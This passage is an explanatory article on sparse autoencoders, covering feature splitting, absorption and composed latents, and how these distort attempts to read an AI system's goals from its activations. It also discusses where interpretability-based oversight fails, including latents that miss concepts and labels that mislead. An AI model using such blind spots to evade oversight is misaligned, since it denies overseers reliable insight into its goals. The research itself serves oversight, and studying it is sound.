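# Feature splitting, absorption and composed features in sparse autoencoders, and what they do to readings of an AI system's goals

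## What sparse autoencoders produce and what reading a goal from them requires

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to interpret it. It rewrites the larger network's internal activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short list of active units. People then try to give each unit a name, such as "Arabic script", "sadness" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by studying its parts. One hope is that an overseer could read an AI system's goals from its internal activity instead of inferring them from its behaviour. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found units for deception, power-seeking and flattery. They also cautioned that the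 existence of such units shows little about how dangerous a model is.

A goal is harder to read from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) than a topic is. A goal such as "the client's profit" involves at least two concepts and a relation between them, and SAEs make systematic errors where concepts overlap or imply one another.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model, so each token produced a vector of 512 activations. Individual neurons were poor units for interpretation. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

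According to the linear representation hypothesis, the meaningful units are directions in this space. If a_i is the direction for concept i and x_i is the strength with which the concept is present, then the activation vector is a weighted sum:

h = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + … + x_m a_m

The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen", as if one could add and subtract gender.

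How much of a model fits this picture is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence against the strong form. The weak form is hard to refute, but success with one concept or model does not show that others will give the same result. Results also depend on which concept is tested. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear classifiers told white stones from black, the distinction a human observer would have tried first, with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. They told "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 per cent accuracy, so the model did have a clean direction for that distinction.

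Superposition is the storage of more concepts than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored two and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it stored the others too, at oblique angles, which caused some interference. Rarity makes this interference tolerable, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k features are active at once, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to store m features so that a linear readout can recover each one. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can find the concepts by looking at neurons one at a time.

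### The encoder and the decoder

The purpose of an SAE is to recover the directions and their strengths from activations alone, without a list of concepts to start from. It has two halves. The encoder computes a strength z_i for each of n learned units, the latents, and n is usually much larger than the number of neurons. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

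ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_n d_n + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent fires only when the activation vector points far enough along that latent's row of W_enc. Column i of W_dec, written d_i, is the decoder direction of latent i. The full set of latents is called the dictionary, and n is its size, or width.

Training minimises reconstruction error together with some pressure towards few active latents. The older form adds a penalty on the sum of the strengths, the L1 norm:

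loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_n|)

A larger λ gives a sparser description. Templeton and colleagues also multiply each strength by the length of its decoder direction, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Researchers care about the L0, the average number of latents active on an input. L1 is a stand-in for it, but it also pulls all strengths towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore used a top-k encoder, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and k fixes the L0 directly.

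Neither loss directly rewards a dictionary for matching the model's concepts. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide dictionary with only one latent active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but that such a dictionary would be of no interest. Sparse reconstruction is a proxy for finding the model's concepts, and the disputes in the later sections are largely about how good a proxy it is.

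The reconstruction is also incomplete. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

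The most important fact about this design for reading goals is that the encoder determines when a latent fires, while the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. A latent's encoder and decoder directions need not match, even in a perfect dictionary. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" and a "happy" feature. To use invented numbers, suppose the model represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). These overlap, so a readout along (1, 0) would register some "cat" in any happy text. A readout along (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so the right encoder row for "cat" is (1, −1), while the right decoder direction is (1, 0).

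Here the difference is useful because it cancels interference. The same freedom allows a latent to carry the direction of one concept while it fires under the conditions of another. This can happen most easily when concepts form a hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as the child of another if the parent is present whenever the child is. "Dog" is a child of "animal", and the word "short" is a child of "starts with S". A faithful description of "short" needs two active latents. A dictionary can use just one, without making the reconstruction worse, by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent.

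### How latents get their names

A trained SAE produces numbered latents without labels. Researchers usually label a latent by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and looking for what they have in common. When there are millions of latents, they have a language model read the passages and write a description. A second model then tries to predict from the description where the latent will fire on new text, and the latent's interpretability score measures how well it does.

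This procedure starts from where the latent fires, so it mainly tests precision, the share of firings on which the named concept is present. It tests recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, much less. Bricken and colleagues could measure both for one latent because Unicode defines which characters belong to the Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens and 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent fired, rising to 98 per cent among strong firings. Yet the latent failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places, which looking only at the top passages would not have revealed.

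Most concepts, unlike scripts, can't be identified by a Unicode block. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand firings for each of several latents and found that strong firings fitted the label well. They reported that recall was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept, and they left it to later work.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They showed a language model fifteen passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. Among 1,347 latents of a million-latent dictionary with interpretability scores of 0.9 or more, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts doesn't explain these failures,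 since human judges rated 79 per cent of the texts they saw that failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the original passages, compared with 83 per cent of genuine passages. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider.

The test behind the figure of six per cent for well-named latents is lenient in one respect, because it uses texts that resemble the latent's own top passages. A latent named "profit" could pass easily even if it fired only on profits in company reports. The filtering may also make the result look better than it is, because Tian and colleagues had to discard about four fifths of the latents they sampled, and they note that this may favour simpler ones.

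Labels that are too broad make the problem worse. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists under web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the latent, which was actually triggered by the programming language Dart. Gao and colleagues describe the same failure in a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" and gets a high score for the explanation "stop". They call this good recall and poor precision because they grade how well an explanation predicts the unit's firings, as does *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). An explanation that covers far more text than the unit fires on has poor precision by that measure, but it also means that the unit has poor recall as a detector of the concept in its name. In what follows, precision and recall always refer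 to the latent as a detector.

### Two ways to read a combined goal

A combined goal contains more than one concept. For example, an assistant that works for "the client's profit" differs from one that works for profit, whoever gets it, and from one that works for the client's interests in general. Combined goals also involve parent and child concepts. Here profit is a parent and the client's profit is its child, because every case of the client's profit is a case of profit.

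The simplest way to read such a goal is to list the latents that are active while the model chooses what to do. If "profit" and "client" appear, the overseer infers that the model is weighing the client's profit. But a latent can be active because the text mentions something, even if the latent doesn't affect the choice. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, then measured each active latent's effect on the answer by setting the latents to zero one at a time (ablation). Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, had one of the five largest effects but ranked seventieth by activity. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that latents with a large effect on an answer can be far down a list ordered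 by activity.

The other way is to compute what each latent contributes to whatever the model acts to increase. Suppose that this quantity is a linear function of the activations, w·h, for some fixed vector w. Put the SAE's reconstruction in place of h, and the value breaks up into a sum over latents:

w·h ≈ w·b_dec + z_1 (w·d_1) + z_2 (w·d_2) + … + z_n (w·d_n)

The latent's readout weight, w·d_i, depends on the decoder direction alone, while z_i comes from the encoder. For example, a model planning a client's budget might have a "spreadsheet" latent at strength 6 with readout weight 0, and a "profit" latent at strength 2 with readout weight 1.5. "Spreadsheet" ranks first in the list of active latents, but it contributes 0 to the readout, while "profit" contributes 3.

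Templeton and colleagues did this kind of calculation for the Bryant question, using the gradient of the difference between two candidate answers in place of w. Eight of the ten latents with the largest contributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects. The formula fits reward models even better because their last step is linear. These models score responses so that developers can train another model on the scores. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and uses an SAE to split its score into contributions from latents, and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the SAE into the reward model.

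A reward function, however, is a standard that developers apply during training, and the trained model may pursue something else. No one has shown that a deployed model's goals take the form w·h. *Utility Engineering* (2025) claims that language models develop utility functions, but says that what these value systems contain remains unclear. The linear valuation is a simplification, used here because it makes each error easy to trace. A gradient cannot fully replace w, because it describes small changes around one input and can differ at the next.

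The simplification also leaves out structure that combined goals may need. If "client" and "profit" have separate directions, a linear valuation adds a separate amount for each, so it cannot value profit only when the profit is the client's. That would require another direction for the combination. Relations between concepts can also be lost. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, observe that if a network only adds a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, a duck on a capybara gets the same representation as a capybara on a duck. Similarly, "the client's gain at the rival's expense" and "the rival's gain at the client's expense" would have the same representation. Networks may have ways of binding concepts to roles, and Wattenberg and Viégas survey several candidates, but a plain list of concepts would not show who is supposed to gain.

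Even where the simplification holds, both readings depend on the names of the latents, and three recurring errors make those names misleading. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. In feature absorption, the latent for a parent concept fails to fire where the latent for a child concept fires, because the child's latent also carries the parent's direction. A composed latent represents a combination, such as "blue square", in place of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

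Researchers disagree about the implications. Chanin and colleagues argue that optimizing for sparsity itself produces the wrong units wherever concepts form hierarchies, and that adjusting the dictionary size or sparsity is unlikely to fix this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries with enough units and a suitable sparsity recover the right ones, including both parents and children. Others want to keep the SAE and fix its training objective. Another view is that an investigator can uncover a model's goal without a correct dictionary.

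## How a specific concept absorbs a general one

When feature absorption affects the word "short", the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate on it, so an observer who relies on that latent misses the word. Chanin and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty itself encourages this arrangement. Their evidence is a proof, toy models whose true concepts they chose, and a spelling experiment on Google's language model Gemma-2-2B.

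### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The proof concerns a parent concept with direction f1 and a child concept with direction f2. Both directions have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other. With probability p10, the parent occurs alone and the activation vector is h = f1. With probability p11, both occur and h = f1 + f2. The child never occurs alone, because it implies the parent.

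Chanin and colleagues then describe a family of SAEs that differ only in a number δ between 0 and 1. Latent 1 stands for the parent and latent 2 for the child:

encoder rows: f1 − δf2 for latent 1, f2 for latent 2

decoder directions: f1 for latent 1, f2 + δf1 for latent 2

At δ = 0 there is no absorption, and each latent detects one concept and adds that concept to the reconstruction. At δ = 1 absorption is complete. The parent latent's encoder subtracts the child's direction from the parent's, so the latent detects the parent concept only when the child concept is absent. The child latent's decoder adds the parent's whole direction along with the child's.

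The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. When the parent occurs alone, latent 1 fires at strength 1 and latent 2 stays at 0, so the output is f1. When both occur, latent 1 fires at 1 − δ and latent 2 at 1, which gives

ĥ = (1 − δ) f1 + (f2 + δf1) = f1 + f2

Whatever the parent latent stops supplying, the child latent makes up. Reconstruction error is zero throughout, so it gives training no reason to prefer one δ to another. The L1 penalty does. The strengths add up to 1 when the parent occurs alone and to 2 − δ when both occur, so the average cost is

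p11 (2 − δ) + p10

The sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ, the degree of absorption, grows. Suppose the parent occurs in 25 per cent of activations and the child in 5 per cent, always with the parent. Then p11, the probability that both occur, is 0.05, and p10, the probability that the parent occurs without the child, is 0.20. The penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. The loss is lower with absorption for any positive weight on sparsity.

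One might suspect that the saving comes only from the length of f2 + δf1, since longer decoder directions allow smaller strengths. But the result survives when every decoder direction must have length 1. The child latent then has to fire √(1 + δ²) times as strongly, and the cost when both concepts occur becomes

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. In the example, the average cost falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, extend the argument to concepts of any strength. If the parent has strength z1 and the child z2, separate latents cost z1 + z2, while absorbing a share α of the parent costs (1 − α)z1 + √((αz1)² + z2²), which is always less.

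A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active at once. Jin and colleagues point out that full absorption needs only one active latent where separate latents need two, so the SAE can use another latent to reconstruct something else. Under L1, every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty, whereas in a top-k SAE the number of active latents stays at two until absorption is complete, at δ = 1.

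The proof assumes that the two directions are orthogonal, but a similar argument works when they overlap, with f1·f2 = c. Encoder rows need not match decoder directions, so we can choose a row e1 that gives 1 on f1 and 0 on f2, and a row e2 that does the reverse. With e1 − δe2 and e2 as the encoder rows, the strengths in the proof and the perfect reconstruction stay the same. If the decoder directions have length 1, the sparsity penalty when both concepts occur is (1 − δ) + √(1 + 2cδ + δ²). This still falls as δ grows, though by less when the overlap is large. At c = 0.5, it falls from 2 to 1.73 as δ goes from 0 to 1. Superposition is a more serious gap. The proof does not cover it, because no encoder row can then ignore all the other concepts exactly.

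The argument also compares only SAEs from one family. It shows that an SAE with separate latents for parent and child can lower its loss by absorbing, but not that training moves it in that direction. Chanin and colleagues make their conclusion conditional on the SAE learning weights of this form.

### Toy models and partial absorption

One experiment trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million synthetic examples. The examples were built from four concepts with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. One concept occurred in 25 per cent of examples and the other three in 5 per cent each, always at strength 1. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with one latent for each.

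Chanin and colleagues then made one of the rare concepts occur only together with the common one, still in 5 per cent of examples, so the frequencies match those in the calculation above. The SAE learned the solution that the proof describes. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent added both directions. The latents for the two independent concepts were as accurate as before. Since the two runs differed only in which concepts occurred together, the hierarchy must have caused the error.

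Concepts in a real model vary in strength, and few of them imply one another without exception. In one variant of the toy model, the parent's strength therefore varied from example to example. In another, 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent. Absorption appeared in both variants but was incomplete, and Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. Some of the strengths they report are:

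| Variant | True parent | True child | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent varies in strength | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Parent varies in strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies in strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Parent varies in strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

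When the parent varies in strength, the child latent still adds a fixed amount of the parent direction, about 0.78, and the parent latent adds only the remainder. That remainder is 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75 nothing remains, so the parent latent turns off. Someone who read the parent latent's value of 0.22 would conclude that the parent was barely present when it was at full strength.

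Absorption causes errors when the child occurs without the parent, because the child's latent then adds part of a parent that is not there. The SAE learned a weaker form of absorption, in which the child latent supplied about a third of the parent direction and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. Absorption therefore does not require a strict hierarchy, but exceptions to the hierarchy weaken the effect.

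Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a batch top-k SAE, which keeps the largest strengths across a batch of inputs so that k latents are active per input on average. This shows that absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty. The data had twelve concepts. The parent occurred in 40 per cent of examples, the child in 60 per cent of those, and each of the other ten independently in 15 per cent. An average example therefore contained 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 concepts, but k was set to 2. The SAE could not use a separate latent for every concept present without exceeding that average, whereas full absorption would lower the number needed to 1.90. The experiment leaves open whether a top-k SAE with a large enough k to represent every concept would also absorb, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's claim that a suitable sparsity recovers both parents and children depends on the answer.

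None of these toy models contains superposition, because each has either far fewer concepts than dimensions or directions that are orthogonal by construction. Each SAE was also built around a known list of concepts, which nobody has for a language model.

### The first-letter experiment

Experimenters can tell that a latent has wrongly failed to fire only if they know when it should fire. Spelling makes this easy because anyone can check the first letter of a word. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at the new word.

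"A is for Absorption" trained a linear probe, a linear classifier that uses the whole activation vector, for each letter. If the probe for S recognises "short", the activations contain the information that the word starts with S. It then looked for the latent that best matched each probe in SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, with dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. It scored probes and latents by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, at most 1. No SAE matched the probes. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

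In a layer 3 dictionary of 16,000 latents with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and the passages that activate it most contain variants of "short".

The decoder direction of latent 1085 contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, where 0 means the directions are at right angles and 1 means they are identical. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity and would be easy to overlook. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

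Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation experiment to test whether the model uses this contribution. They took the model's score for the correct letter, minus its average score for the other 25, and measured how far this margin fell when they set each latent to zero. It fell by more than 6 for latent 1085 and by well under 0.5 for every other latent. To check whether the effect came from something else that latent 1085 represents, they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, and the effect nearly vanished. So for this word, the model's knowledge of the first letter depends on the small "starts with S" component of a latent whose obvious label is "short".

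### The absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, in four steps:

1. They identify the latents that represent a letter, starting with the best one and adding another as long as it raises the F1 by more than 0.03. This prevents the metric from counting ordinary splitting as absorption, for example where one latent covers words with a capital L and another covers words with a small l.
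2. They collect the words that start with the letter and that the probe classifies correctly, but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. They estimate the ablation effect of each active latent on these words. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
4. They divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

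They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but report that the exact values matter little. For example, the required lead in ablation effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with lower L0. It varied a great deal by letter but not obviously by layer. They also found absorption in SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with both L1 and top-k training.

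Chanin and colleagues believe that the metric underestimates the problem because it counts only cases where the letter's own latents are completely inactive and a single latent dominates. It therefore misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the letter's direction. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer, and ablating anything at the word's position has little effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, drops the ablation and measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. This works in later layers but no longer provides evidence that the model uses the contribution.

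### What later measurements on spelling add

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed re-measurement in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They applied a version of the revised criterion to 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that contain only English letters. Half of the SAEs were top-k and half used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Each dictionary had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

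Absorption turned out to depend heavily on sparsity. In the widest top-k dictionaries it affected 22 to 32 per cent of correctly classified words when the L0 was between 20 and 40. At an L0 of 160 or more it affected at most 2.4 per cent in any top-k SAE. This seems to tell against the claim that adjusting the sparsity is unlikely to solve the problem, but the denser dictionaries had a different fault. The following figures are for the widest top-k dictionary and are averages over the 26 letters:

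| L0 | How often the letter's latent fires when a more specific one does | Precision of the letter's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 160 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 640 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

In this range of settings, absorption and precision both fell as L0 rose. The letter's latent stops missing words that start with the letter but begins to fire on words that don't. At an L0 of 640, the latent that best matches a letter fires on at least half of the words for about nine different letters, so it is useless for telling which letter a word starts with.

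A low absorption rate can also hide a worse failure. ReLU SAEs had absorption rates of at most 7.8 per cent, which compares well with the top-k results. When their L0 was below about 50, however, the latents for a letter fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of its words, and no other latent carried the letter's direction on the rest. The metric did not count the missed words as absorbed because the dictionary had no reliable representation of the letter for a child latent to absorb.

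Zhang and colleagues also examined why the parent latent doesn't fire. A latent in a top-k SAE fires only if its encoder score is positive and among the k largest. At k = 20, the parent's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the words where only a child latent fired, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a random latent. So the encoder had usually detected the letter, but the parent's score was too low to make the top k. With k at 80 or more, it was far too low, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900. In the proof, by contrast, the parent's encoder subtracts the child until the score is exactly zero. The subtraction doesn't have to go that far in a top-k SAE, because a weak positive score outside the top k also keeps the parent off the list of active latents.

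A latent can fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. The latent for B missed many Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", but no other latent had absorbed the letter on those words. The model encodes their first letter only weakly. The labels on letter latents can also be inaccurate. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "has a B near the start" would describe it better than "starts with B". Across all 36 SAEs and 26 letters, only 5 per cent of the letter latents selected in this way came close to matching their letter. Without a probe to establish what the model represents, an observer who sees a latent fail to fire cannot tell whether the cause is absorption, a poor label or a gap in what the model represents.

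### Concepts with meaning

Spelling is an unusually favourable setting for absorption. Each of the 26 letters begins thousands of words, a given word always begins with the same letter, and SAEs often have latents for single words, which can absorb the first-letter feature. "Profit" and "the client's profit" also form a strict logical hierarchy, but nobody knows whether a model represents them as neatly. The absorption percentages for first letters therefore can't be applied to other concepts. Recent work on language models still relies largely on the spelling test. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes an SAE with an explicit hierarchy but also measures absorption with the first-letter task.

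Images provide some evidence about semantic concepts. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained SAEs on the activations of three models that process images: CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. They had no list of correct parents and children, so they inferred that one latent was another's parent if it was usually active when the other was. Some of the resulting hierarchies make sense. One has a latent for birds at the top, a latent for chickens below it, and latents for roosters, hens and eggs below that.

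In ordinary top-k SAEs, the parent latents in these hierarchies rarely fired together with any of their children, and when a parent and child did both fire, their strengths were inconsistent. The parent was frequently weaker than the child, even though an image that is clearly of a rooster is just as clearly of a bird. Grandien and colleagues use the term "soft absorption" for this pattern, in which the parent latent gets weaker as the child latent fires more strongly. The toy models suggest that this happens because the child latent carries part of the parent direction, so the more strongly it fires, the less of that direction is left for the parent latent to add. Soft absorption persisted in SAEs with modified training objectives that reduced ordinary absorption, and the pattern was similar for all three models.

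These results can't provide a rate of absorption, because a pair of latents enters the hierarchy only if the parent usually fires along with the child, so complete absorption would exclude the pair. Weak firing by a parent can also be correct. Grandien and colleagues expect parents to be stronger only on average, because an image may clearly show an egg without making it clear that the egg came from a chicken. They did not use ablation to check whether the child latents had taken over the parents' role.

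The nearest equivalent for text is *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studied SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160m. It used families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". It uses "absorption" in almost the reverse of the usual sense, to mean that a single "fruit" latent replaces the latents for particular fruits.

Their theory nevertheless helps clarify what kind of error absorption is. They write the direction for "apple" as v + αr, where v is the direction all fruits share, r is what distinguishes apples, and α is the size of that distinctive part. If k fruits are present and each active latent adds a penalty of λ, using a separate latent for each fruit gives a loss of λk. Using a single "fruit" latent gives a loss of λ + α²k, because it leaves out what distinguishes each fruit. The single latent therefore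 has the lower loss only if λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). When only one fruit is present, the "fruit" latent's loss is never lower, so the best description that uses one latent is an "apple" latent that contains the shared "fruit" direction.

Chanin and colleagues would call that same latent an absorbing one. Both theories give the same activation vector and the same latent as the one with the lowest training loss. They differ only in whether "apple" has its own direction that excludes "fruit". The vector alone can't show which theory is right, because v + αr is the same vector whether it is counted as one concept or two. An interpreter needs to know whether the model uses the "fruit" component separately. The ablation experiment on "short" showed that the model does use the general component separately for first letters, because its answer depended only on the "starts with S" component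 of the latent.

The WordNet experiments do not settle whether absorption happens with nouns. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues measured how often the members of a noun family share the same most active latent. They had preregistered a prediction that this would have a correlation of −0.6 or lower with their theoretical threshold, but they found +0.41, most of which reflected family size. They then developed a measure based on decoder directions, which showed the predicted pattern in held-out families, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. This is evidence that these SAEs reflect the structure of noun families, but decoder directions cannot show whether a "fruit" latent fails to activate when the text mentions an apple.

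## How dictionaries split concepts and learn combinations in place of parts

Unlike absorption, which leaves gaps in a general latent, feature splitting replaces the latent altogether. Bricken and colleagues introduced the term, and one of their main examples was base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on activations from the same model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

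Two of the three latents were fairly easy to name, since one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. Both raised the probability of nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent raised the probability of digits much less, probably because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so the next token is never a digit. It was less obvious what the third latent responded to. The researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, and worked out that it fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The passages that activated it most contained stretches that decode into readable characters, while those for the other two latents did not.

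Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one broad latent. On this view, the narrow latents are closer to the truth, though the broad ones are still useful. But the researchers also noticed that latents in one dictionary could both split and merge to form those in the next larger one, so the dictionaries did not form a tidy tree. Merging is hard to explain if a wider dictionary only draws finer distinctions.

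### Harmless splits, arbitrary splits and missing concepts

Some splits cause an interpreter little trouble. The separate latents for capital and small L each follow a clear rule, so an interpreter can check both to find out whether a word starts with L. If both decoder directions contain the "starts with L" direction, adding the two latents' contributions to a linear readout also gives the right total. But someone who has found only the capital-L latent and labelled it "starts with L" will miss most of the words that do.

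Other splits follow no rule that a person can state. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that completes it, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two comes first. They then trained SAEs only on activations from these sentences. One set of activations came from an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that copies the answer.

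The order of the names has two possible values, so two latents could represent it, but the SAEs consistently used ten or more. Each latent fired on a small subset of the sentences with a given order. These subsets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues checked whether this was overfitting by comparing SAEs with different random starting points and different training sentences. The order latents resembled one another across these SAEs more than chance would predict, so random variation in training does not fully explain the splitting.

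Makelov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a toy model with two round clouds of points, one for each value of a binary attribute. An ideal SAE would have one latent per cloud, but an SAE with many latents and a suitable random initialisation had a lower total loss than the ideal one, for any strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. Minimising the training loss can therefore lead to an arbitrary split. They add that this may not be a failure at the SAE's own task, because the sparsest good description of the activations need not include a binary attribute. But two latents would still be more useful to someone who wants to know the order of the names.

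These SAEs used ten or more latents for a binary attribute but had very few for the repeated names. The attention head represents both the repeated name and the answer name, and ablating either changes the difference between their log-probabilities by about 0.5. At the best setting of the sparsity penalty, the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 81 to 85 per cent of the answer names, depending on dictionary size, but for only 5 to 10 per cent of the repeated names.

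Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion and suspect that it happens because the directions for the answer names have slightly larger magnitudes. To test this, they subtracted increasing fractions of those directions from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more latents the SAEs learned for the repeated names. An interpreter who found no latent for the repeated name would have concluded that the head ignores the name, although the ablation shows that the head uses it.

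### Why a latent for "blue square" costs less than two

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with colours and shapes to explain how splitting and merging can happen together. A network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and every input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so every input activates two latents. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination of colour and shape, and only one latent is active per input.

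The L1 penalty also favours combinations, by the same arithmetic as full absorption. Suppose all directions have length 1, the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and both concepts are present at strength 1. The penalty is then √2, or about 1.41, for a single "blue square" latent and 2 for separate latents.

Unlike a child and its parent, "blue" and "square" do not imply each other, so composition can affect even independent concepts. It also causes splitting, because a dictionary of nine combinations has no "blue" latent and instead spreads "blue" over "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle".

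The limit on composition is the number of latents it requires. If inputs have k slots and each slot can take n values, the parts need nk latents and the combinations need n^k. The penalty per input, under the same assumptions as before, falls from k to √k:

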